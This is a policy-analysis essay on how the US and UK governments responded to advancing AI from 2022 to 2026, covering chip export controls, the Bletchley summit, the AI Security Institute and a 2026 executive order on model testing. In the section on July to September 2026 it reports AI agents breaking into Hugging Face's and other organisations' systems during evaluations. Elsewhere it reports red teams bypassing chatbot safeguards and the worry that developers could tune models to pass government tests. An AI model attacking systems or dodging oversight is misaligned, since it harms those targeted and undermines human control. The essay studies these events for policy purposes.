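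The nearest thing to a focusing event was the crisis that followed a visit to Taiwan on 2 August by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House. China sent warships and nearly 200 aircraft and fired missiles into the sea around the island. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" and made work already under way more urgent, but that the controls were not a response to it. Biden had given his approval months earlier, which supports the official's account. The crisis may have affected the rule's timing and probably made it easier to defend, but it can't explain why officials wrote it.

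It is harder to say how much of the decision came from the argument about computing power and how much from rivalry with China. Several statements suggest that AI mattered at the time and not only in hindsight. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered three weeks before the rule, Sullivan placed computing and AI in one of three families of technology that he expected to matter most over the next decade. He credited recent discoveries to better hardware, algorithms and large datasets, which are close to the ingredients of a scaling law. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, written that October at another Washington think tank, called the rule a policy on AI as well as on semiconductors. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan, while still in office, also described the controls as related to AI.

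The public case for the rule was different. Estevez talked about precision-guided weapons, radar and supercomputers, and about AI that China was already using to repress its own population. Buchanan recalled that he and his colleagues had cited nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and he insisted that the rule made sense without any assumption about human-level AI. In *‘An Act of War’* (Palmer, 2023), Emily Kilcrease, a former trade official, described a broader aim. She said the United States had chosen technologies in which it thought China should not advance, and these happened to be the ones that would drive economic growth. Estevez denied that damaging China's economy was a goal.

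The order in which the plan grew helps separate the two motives. During the presidential transition, the new staff already had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment, which they then extended to AI chips. Rivalry with China would probably have led to equipment controls anyway, just as it had led to the measures against Huawei. The argument about computing power better explains the restrictions on AI chips and the hurry over the H100. This account relies heavily on people who made the policy and are proud of it. Chhabra, whom several former officials called a key architect, later became head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

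Biden's staff could act without a public event because the people who understood the trend held the relevant posts and could connect it to something the president already wanted. On technological competition with China, Biden had told his team to "go for the jugular". In Kingdon's terms, his election opened the policy window. Phillips and his colleagues in Downing Street were hearing much the same about AI between 2020 and 2022. But as far as the public record shows, they had no finished proposal to match the American one, no ready legal power and no existing goal of the prime minister's that would have helped such a proposal advance.

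Even with these advantages, the process was slow. Buchanan remembered someone in a meeting telling him that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but the rest of them were dealing with practice. The rule came out 29 months after GPT-3. If the compute used for frontier models grew fivefold a year, it would have risen nearly 50-fold by then. Officials also got a technical detail wrong, which let Nvidia design slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market that the Commerce Department had to ban a year later.

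### Britain in the spring of 2023

British ministers made their main decisions in public view after ChatGPT's release. They read the AI Council's warning in December 2022 and announced a taskforce in March 2023. In April, Jeremy Fleming, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, jointly briefed the Cabinet on AI's capabilities and risks.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told his colleagues that AI could be among the most important policies of the next few years, according to the Jersey Evening Post. The only specific risk Downing Street mentioned afterwards was disinformation. When reporters asked about threats to humanity, a spokesman said the government was well aware of the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and restated the existing policy of flexible regulation. The briefing is good evidence that the Cabinet recognised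 the issue, but ministers did not change any policy that day.

More warnings soon followed. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he no longer believed AI would take 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people. Later that month the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Hiroshima and agreed to discuss generative AI through a joint process. This made AI a normal subject for heads of government, which lowered the political risk of going further.

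On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the Cabinet room. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that after a polite conversation about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he wanted to know why the three had signed a statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety did not publish that statement until 30 May, so Sunak may have seen it early, or the magazine's sources may have merged two conversations.

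All three developers agreed to let the government test new models before release. TIME calls this the first such agreement between a government and the leading developers. Sunak announced it at a conference in June, before his staff had worked out what "early or priority access" meant in practice. He got the promise quickly because his request was small and specific and needed no law.

The other decision was to hold an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November. A week after it ended, Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise it as Sunak's representative, explained the reasoning to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of about $60 million, and that he expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to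 100 times as much, or $600 million to $6 billion. More investment made models more capable, he said, but neither the government nor the developers could predict what a new model would be able to do.

Ganguli and colleagues had made almost the same argument in 2022, but Clifford used it to set a deadline. He argued that if much stronger models were coming in 2024, governments had to meet before then, in what he called the calm before the storm. His forecast was reasonable. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have risen 25-fold between the summers of 2022 and 2024, which is within his range. However, his range was for spending, which would have grown more slowly because the same money buys more compute each year.

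The clearest case of a head of government acting on a scaling trend is Sunak's, at least as his representative, Clifford, described it to Parliament. Clifford had joined the technology department only ten weeks before giving evidence, after Sunak announced the summit, so part of his explanation may be second-hand. Scaling had also followed a regular trend since at least 2020 without leading a British prime minister to act. ChatGPT and warnings from well-known scientists seem to have made ministers willing to listen, and the trend then gave them a reason to act that year rather than later.

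Sunak had other motives. He had created a science and technology department that February and wanted Britain to be a "science superpower". Britain also had little legal authority over the American companies that build most leading models, so a summit was one of the few measures open to him, and a cheap one. These motives and limits help explain why he chose a summit instead of a law.

The 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Nine companies agreed to let a smaller group of governments test their models before release, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. Clifford said that in the summer his team would have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. He conceded that the declaration created no formal obligations and that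 the companies could in theory withdraw from the testing agreement. Judged by what would remain if the ministers left, only the testing body, which had £100 million in public money, counted as action, and the rest was recognition.

### Washington's change of course

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes similar remarks from other officials, and the administration's policy matched them. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to share safety tests with the government. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards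 and Innovation (CAISI).

These officials could easily have found out about the trend. METR published its first time-horizon results in March 2025, and Anthropic's leaders were briefing Congress that year. Federal policy on testing hardly changed in the 14 months between Vance's speech and April 2026, although the time horizon of leading models would have grown about tenfold in that period at the rate METR measured.

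In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company limited access to about 50 organisations. Officials could test the model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute received access and, within a week, published an evaluation warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The US National Security Agency began using the model to search for flaws in Microsoft products. When Anthropic proposed giving about 120 companies access, the White House objected on security grounds.

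In early May, about a month after Mythos appeared, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. The administration was also discussing a formal government review of new models before release, returning to an idea that its own officials had mocked.

Platformer attributes the change to Mythos. Its columnist, Casey Newton, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so this judgment is worth checking against other facts. Anthropic had very little goodwill in Washington. The administration had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and was defending that attempt in court. It is therefore more likely that officials believed what their own agencies were seeing than that they changed policy as a favour to the company.

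Trump then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed it after reported calls from David Sacks and technology executives, saying that he did not like "certain aspects", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the bargaining, relying partly on a single unnamed source. Some officials wanted compulsory testing before release. Sacks, by then an adviser outside the White House, secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter review of 30 days. He and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, also pressed for a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow their product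 releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The administration publicised its refusal to require licensing, repeating it in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under the order, agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer of such a model could choose to give the government 30 days to examine it before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump also told agencies to strengthen their own defences and set up a clearinghouse for information about software weaknesses.

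The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would miss models if major developers declined to take part or if agencies drew the criteria too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that Trump had given the agencies no new money for the scheme. The order was a decision, because it changed what federal staff had to do by set dates, but it placed no duty on the companies whose models had caused the alarm.

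The order's subject is strong evidence that Mythos prompted it. The government tested for the ability that Mythos had just shown, and the Washington Times (2026) observed that the order's language was about cybersecurity and national defence, not AI safety. A government worried about AI progress in general would also have had reason to test for biological weapons and loss of control.

The voluntary approach came under strain within weeks. Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of Fable, a newer Anthropic model, and the administration responded by placing export controls on it. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. Officials had refused to create a licensing system, but they stopped a particular model using a legal power designed for other purposes. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*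 quotes a source familiar with the case who thought an agreed scale for rating the severity of such weaknesses might have prevented the controls. No such scale existed, and the government and the company had no shared view of how severe a weakness had to be before anyone raised the alarm.

By 10 July, both Anthropic and OpenAI had released their latest models widely after talks with officials. Altman called the process "very productive", while Representative Josh Gottheimer complained of "far too much confusion". The White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. That may not have reassured OpenAI, which had just seen a competitor lose access to its own product.

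### The incidents and warnings of July to September 2026

Up to this point, officials had acted on what models could do in tests. In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In late August METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

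Warnings from inside the industry then became much stronger. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation. The same week an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Altman promised OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested the industry did not need to slow down together. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council.

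In Kingdon's terms, the conditions for a binding law were in place except for political support in the White House. The problem had real victims, Anthropic had published a legislative proposal in June, and two of the leading companies were asking for rules. But by mid-September Trump had dismissed the need for guardrails, saying that AI needed only a strong and smart president. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside auditors, and a few days later he named the head of a new Super Intelligence Force.

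The incidents had some effect. A US senator opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack, on 25 September the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, and in October the British government proposed a power to inspect AI companies. But the most visible AI incident so far did not persuade the US president to accept compulsory testing, which he had rejected in the spring.

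### Which explanation the timing supports

There are five competing explanations for these decisions: the long-run trend in AI progress, a demonstrated AI ability, an incident with victims, public opinion and rivalry with China. The time between each decision and the event that most plausibly prompted it helps to distinguish between these explanations.

| Decision | Most plausible prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|
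| Chip export controls, October 2022 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 29 months |
| Access to models for UK testing, May 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 6 months |
| US testing agreements, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 1 month |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | 11 weeks |

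The timing of the American decisions of May and June 2026 clearly favours the explanation that officials responded to demonstrated ability. The trend had continued while officials dismissed it, so it alone cannot explain why they changed their minds when they did. The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain the decisions either, because it had not happened yet. Trump's order also dealt with the specific ability that Mythos had demonstrated. The controls on Fable fit the same pattern, since they followed a report about one model's weakness.

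The chip controls are the best evidence that the long-run trend can move a government to act, because no new product, accident or public campaign came shortly before Biden approved them. The trend had this effect because the people writing the policy had read the scaling-law paper. In Britain, it served mainly as a reason for urgency after ChatGPT had caught ministers' attention. People who can interpret a trend may act on it years early, but none of these cases shows a trend alone persuading a sceptical leader.

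Rivalry with China was present throughout, so it explains the content of American decisions much better than their timing. In 2022 it was a reason to restrict chip sales to China. In May 2026 Trump gave American competitiveness as his reason for cancelling the stricter order. The rivalry therefore supported intervention or restraint depending on whether a rule would fall on Chinese buyers or American developers. An adviser who cites China to get a minister's attention can expect opponents to cite it too.

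Public opinion is the weakest explanation for these decisions. Hardly any voters were thinking about AI in early 2022. By 2026, according to Platformer, a backlash against data centres was putting Trump at odds with some of his own supporters, which may have made officials more willing to be seen acting. But a government trying to please those voters would have addressed electricity prices or planning permission, and Trump ordered classified tests of AI's hacking ability. Opinion could matter more for legislation, which needs many votes, than it did for these decisions by presidents and prime ministers.

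All of this rests on a few cases, mostly chosen because a government did act. The choice of prompts in the table is also a judgment, and dating Britain's decision from Hinton's warning would give a gap of three weeks instead of six months. The order that Trump cancelled in May and the absence of a law in September are useful checks, because the same demonstration and an even more dramatic incident did not lead to compulsory rules. In both cases officials knew about the problem and a proposal existed, but the president did not want it.

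Officials also moved so quickly in 2026 that they had to use what was already available. A month is too short to design a testing system, hire people to run it and negotiate with companies. The administration could bring back testing before release because CAISI still existed and its predecessor had signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Nobody had prepared a procedure for Fable, so officials used export controls instead. CAISI's operating budget was $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought the center needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

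## Setting up a specialist team inside government

A government can respond to a new AI model within a month only if it already employs people who know how to test such models. A specialist team is a government unit whose staff can build or test AI models themselves. Britain's team, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is the best documented. Ministers announced it in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT had caught their attention, and in January 2025 TIME considered it the most advanced in any government.

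### Building the British team

The team's mandate was too broad at first. In June 2023 the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave it the jobs of researching AI safety and building up British capability in foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These jobs need different staff, and a team that helps to build a national model has a reason to assess it leniently. By November ministers had settled on testing and research. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That mission suits a technology whose overall progress is predictable but whose specific abilities are not. However, the team's success is hard to judge because nobody can count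 the surprises it has prevented.

A new team also needs a sponsor, a politician who protects it and can settle its disputes with other departments. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, did this for the taskforce. According to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary, while that department's most senior civil servant answered for the spending. Hogarth could therefore draw on the prime minister's authority without building his own payroll and finance offices.

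Ministers committed £100 million in April 2023, two months before they named a chair. Government backing had reached £360 million by May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. Both later figures cover an unstated number of years, so neither gives the annual budget.

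The government modelled its AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's coronavirus vaccines. Coleman and Lawrence's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* gives three reasons for the vaccine unit's success. It had aims that anyone could measure, such as the number of doses delivered by a date. It had a protected budget, quick approval from ministers and powers that reached into several departments. It was also allowed to make bets that might fail.

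The AI team got only part of this. Ministers promised it the same "delegated authority", but it remained subject to ordinary Treasury controls and appointment rules, and AISI later alluded to the "difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". A bigger difference was that vaccine makers wanted the government as a customer, while AI developers didn't need £100 million from Britain. The team could hire testers with the money but couldn't use it to secure a model for them to test.

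Hogarth was an investor and entrepreneur who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He knew the researchers and company heads, but his AI investments created conflicts of interest, which he later discussed with the Lords committee. The team's director, Ollie Ilott, came from inside government. He had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth, who joked that he was still learning to speak "civil service", relied on him to build the civil service side of the team. The advisory board also combined technical and government experience. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano sat alongside the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. The two officials could take a worrying result to people with security clearance and operational powers.

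When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth claimed that the team had more than 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI. That total could mean ten people with five years each or 25 people with two, so it doesn't show how large the team was.

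Outside partners filled some of the gaps. ARC Evals, which later became METR, helped assess the risks of upcoming models, and the security firm Trail of Bits worked on the risk of cyberattacks. The institute later recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its annual report that July, DSIT (2026) said the institute had over 100 technical staff.

The computing power a team needs depends on the tests it wants to run. Questioning a model through a chat interface takes little computing power, because the model runs on the developer's machines. Retraining a model or studying its internal workings takes far more, and usually requires the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The taskforce got its first computing power through the data science team at 10 Downing Street, so it didn't have to start with a large purchase. In January 2025, TIME reported that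 the institute still lacked the equipment, expertise and access to examine the weights of leading models.

Getting access to the companies' AI models was the hardest task, because the companies had promised it before anyone agreed on what it meant. In the summer of 2023 the government asked for the models' weights. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand it too. Officials found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

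Another problem was that a company able to watch the tests on its own servers might adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass them. According to TIME, the two sides reached a compromise in which the companies would keep no logs and would not make individual testers identify themselves, while the testers would not enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that a tester could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives expert advice on the first can do the same for the second. This measures a model's skill, but not whether its safeguards would make it refuse the dangerous request.

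By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. The total had passed 30 by July 2026.

The weakest part of the original design was the route from findings to ministers. The 2023 policy paper said the institute would share its results with policymakers and with a risk unit in the department, but it did not require ministers to reply. By January 2025 the institute was working on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would indicate a severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation. A threshold that ministers accept in advance links findings to action much more firmly than a report does, because ministers have to explain themselves if a model crosses it and they do nothing.

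### Changes of name, remit and department

The Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. "Frontier" limited the work to the most capable systems, which a small team could realistically test, whereas "foundation model" could describe many ordinary products. The new name also left out what the AI Council had most wanted in 2022, a British capability to build language models.

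In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Taskforces are usually temporary, so the change made the team look permanent, and it gave other countries an institution to copy and work with. Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* listed agreements at launch with the new American institute and with Singapore. Under the policy paper, the institute was not a regulator and was not responsible for decisions to release models. But its remit was wide again, with four priorities for testing: misuse, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

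On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. It stopped focusing on bias and freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in his department. He kept loss of control over AI in its remit, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from their users.

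Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", according to Silicon Republic's *UK’s AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*. This seems inconsistent with his letter, since bias had been part of one of the four testing priorities. The narrower remit made better use of the institute's scarce security knowledge, but people worried about discrimination lost a tester with access to unreleased models. The new name may also have helped in Washington, since JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" that month, although Kyle did not give this as a reason.

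The latest change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up the science and technology department. Responsibility for the institute moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced this move and Burnham's creation of an AI Taskforce to transform public services and promote growth. The taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. He is a former chief scientific adviser whom the government credits with leading the Vaccine Taskforce. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the AI Taskforce's work and attends Cabinet.

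The move brought the institute closer to the people who can overrule a department. It also put the institute next to a newer body with a different purpose and a clearer reporting line to Burnham. The announcement devoted one sentence to AISI and did not name the person its director would report to. Personal ties may help, because Ilott now runs the AI Taskforce, according to Coleman and Lawrence.

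### Four choices for other governments

The main reason to place a team near the head of government is that AI affects many departments. Only the centre of government can overrule a ministry that blocks a plan, and the heads of AI companies are more likely to take a prime minister's call. But such a team depends on the leader's interest, and Sunak lost office about a year after appointing Hogarth. A department can provide steadier funding and a minister who answers questions in Parliament.

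A team inside a department risks being neglected. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, reviewed her department's year in the 2026 annual report without mentioning the institute, although her top civil servant praised it. The department's only key indicator for "technology you can trust" was the share of adults who reported potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which would not change however well AISI tested frontier models. Departments don't always last, either, and this one existed for less than three and a half years. Britain's early arrangement, in which the prime minister backed the team and a department administered it, was probably the best of the options, because it gave the team authority at the start and let it survive a change of governing party.

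Specialists are worth their cost if officials would otherwise have to judge a technical claim by the reputation of whoever makes it, as happened with James Phillips's argument about coronavirus tests. A researcher can check the claim by rerunning the experiment. Generalists know how to hire people within the rules, manage public money and get a paper in front of a minister. They are also easier to find than frontier researchers, whom Hogarth called "some of the hardest people to hire in the world". A team of generalists could pay outsiders to run its tests, but it would struggle to recognise a poor test. Britain hired researchers to run the tests and put an experienced civil servant in charge of the organisation. A smaller government could do the same with a handful of people.

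The choice between an adviser and a regulator depends partly on how good the tests are. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out every risk, and AISI said in 2024 that its tests were not "government safety certificates". A regulator would still have to decide whether to approve each model. If it approved one that later caused harm, it would share the blame and might become slow to approve anything. Companies may also speak more openly to a body that cannot punish them.

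An advisory team has to stay on good terms with AI companies, which Irving told TIME was hard to avoid as long as access was voluntary. The team may therefore hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. One answer is to let a separate regulator use the team's findings, so that the testers do not have to enforce anything.

British ministers moved towards giving the institute a legal basis and then stopped. Radmore, in *Government responds on governance of AI*, summarised a promise to put the institute, then still called the AI Safety Institute, on a statutory footing. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the junior minister, Feryal Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. She did not repeat the promise. When a similar question came up in the Lords that October,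 Lloyd (2025) began her answer in *AI Security Institute* by stressing the institute's research.

A government can get voluntary access much faster than it can pass a law. Sunak obtained it in one meeting, while the promised AI law had still not appeared more than two years after ministers announced it. But a company can withdraw voluntary access just as quickly. A law could protect the institute from a reluctant company by requiring developers to submit a model before offering it in Britain, though they might respond by launching later there or not at all. Such a law also would not help if the American government forbade a company to share its model, as the events of 2026 showed.

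Two proposals try to solve that second problem. Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to offer American companies good terms for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, see the institute's expertise as one of the country's main bargaining strengths. That expertise helped with Anthropic, which gave the institute early access to Mythos when no other non-American body had it. But it gives Britain less bargaining power when Washington wants to run its own tests first.

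### What the Mythos tests produced

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 are the best example of what such a team can do. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Indian Express. Ministers used the findings almost at once. Kendall and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote in *AI cyber threats* (2026), an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before.

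They also passed on the institute's latest estimate, that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the new rate, capabilities would increase eightfold in a year, rather than 2.8-fold. The letter gave no unit, so a chief executive could easily read "capabilities" as the amount of damage an attacker can do.

It is harder to show that the tests changed a decision. Anthropic had already chosen to restrict Mythos when it announced the model, so the published findings can't have caused that restriction. The institute's work did give ministers a reason to write to every business, and figures to cite. But ministers told businesses to take the same precautions as against ordinary cyberattacks: discuss the risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and follow official advice. That may have been sound, since most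 attacks exploit simple weaknesses, but businesses that already took these precautions had nothing new to do.

The test results may have influenced later decisions. On 20 May a parliamentarian asked whether the advances would lead to changes in the government's cybersecurity bill, and the minister began by praising AISI, according to Westminster Brief. In October the government proposed adding a power to inspect AI companies to that bill, and later that month it increased AISI's funding. By then AI agents had attacked real companies, and on 22 October governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Either event could explain the decisions without the April tests.

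The institute also tries to influence developers directly. Its red team, led by the researcher Xander Davies, bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. Davies said that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and "actually strengthen their system with us", but TIME wrote in January 2025 that the institute had not yet proved that its testing made AI safer. The institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. If it published just the number of serious flaws it had reported and the number that companies had fixed, outsiders could judge its effect without learning how to exploit the flaws.

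### Signs that a team is failing

AISI does not seem to have had a full independent evaluation, either from the Institute for Government, a think tank, or from the National Audit Office (NAO), which checks public spending. The NAO's most recent *Science and innovation* titles include an audit of the department's accounts but no study of AISI. Select committees have asked pointed questions, but most of the praise for AISI comes from ministers, who are not neutral. Without a full evaluation, outsiders can look for warning signs.

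| Failure | Early signs |
|---|---|
| Companies refuse access or give it late | First tests take place after release; ministers name some tested models and avoid questions about others |
| Staff leave for companies | Senior posts stay empty; average length of service falls; former officials lobby their old colleagues |
| No minister has to answer the team's reports | Findings appear without a reply or a deadline; Parliament has trouble questioning the team |
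| The team drifts towards promoting AI | Its targets count adoption or investment; critical results become rarer |

The first failure partly happened in 2026. In June, American export controls restricted British access to two Anthropic models for three weeks and, according to Coleman and Lawrence, cut off AISI as well. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed this in a letter to a Commons committee chair. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported him saying that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

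Later that month, news emerged that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that Washington made the request because it wanted to secure American systems first.

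British ministers then spent several weeks negotiating "to retain access", as Narayan put it (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*). On 12 October he announced that AISI was testing the latest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also admitted that a country which relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

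A short delay in testing matters more when the institute is looking for flaws that attackers could exploit than when it is tracking capability trends. If capabilities double every four months, they grow by only about 13% in three weeks, so a late test still measures the trend well. But if testers find a flaw three weeks after release, attackers have already had three weeks to exploit it.

There is less evidence on staff losses. The growth to more than 100 technical staff is encouraging, but many people may also have left. If people stayed for two years on average, a team of 100 would need about 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. AISI should therefore publish the average length of service and the number of leavers who join companies it tests.

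Matt Clifford, who had been vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. Clifford's appointment shows how few people move between the top of government and the companies, and how much each of them may know. It does not show that AISI is losing its researchers, because he was an adviser and not one of the institute's testers.

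Onwurah also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face, and set a deadline of 18 September for a reply. AISI has no comparable way to make a minister respond. Parliament has also had difficulty with the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee had asked to meet AISI in July and waited almost two months for a response, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. The institute was changing departments that month, which may explain the delay. A simple remedy would be to require a minister to reply publicly within two months whenever AISI reports a severe risk, with a secret annex if necessary.

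The greatest long-term danger of the July 2026 arrangement is that AISI will drift towards promoting AI, because the neighbouring AI Taskforce has to deliver growth and adoption. Coleman and Lawrence, who want Britain to adopt AI faster, warn that a taskforce which only gets civil servants to use Claude a little more "will have failed". The October Budget suggests that AISI had not yet lost out. It put more than £415 million of a £700 million AI package, or about 60%, into security, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reported that a further £40 million went to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will be responsible for investigating incidents involving rogue AI agents. Ministers will have to decide where the unit's work ends and AISI's begins.

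techUK, a trade association for technology companies, had lobbied for the institute's extra money. Industry support may mean that AISI is useful to companies, or that they find it easy to live with. OpenAI and Anthropic are also contributing up to £200 million in model credits and access to the Budget's new biosecurity programme. The government can use that help, but it now has more to lose if its testers publish something that either company dislikes.

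## How the structure of government affects who responds first

Governments with the same evidence about AI respond at very different speeds, often because of how they are organised rather than how well their officials understand the subject. They respond faster when a president or prime minister can overrule departments that disagree, and when officials already have the legal authority to act without waiting for a new law. Speed also depends on whether a government can hire specialists and whether several bodies are competing for control of AI policy. To follow a trend that lasts for years, whatever a government sets up also has to survive the next election.

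A leader who sets up a new body in a week usually does so without passing a law, so the next leader can close it just as quickly.

### The US executive and the contest over testing

An American president can direct federal agencies on his own authority but generally needs Congress to place new duties on companies or provide new money. American officials therefore tend to respond first with voluntary agreements, instructions to their own staff and powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

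In November 2023 the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. NIST had long experience of measuring technology and did not regulate companies, so developers had little reason to fear it. But the institute rested on executive decisions rather than its own law, so the next administration could easily redirect it. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security and foreign models.

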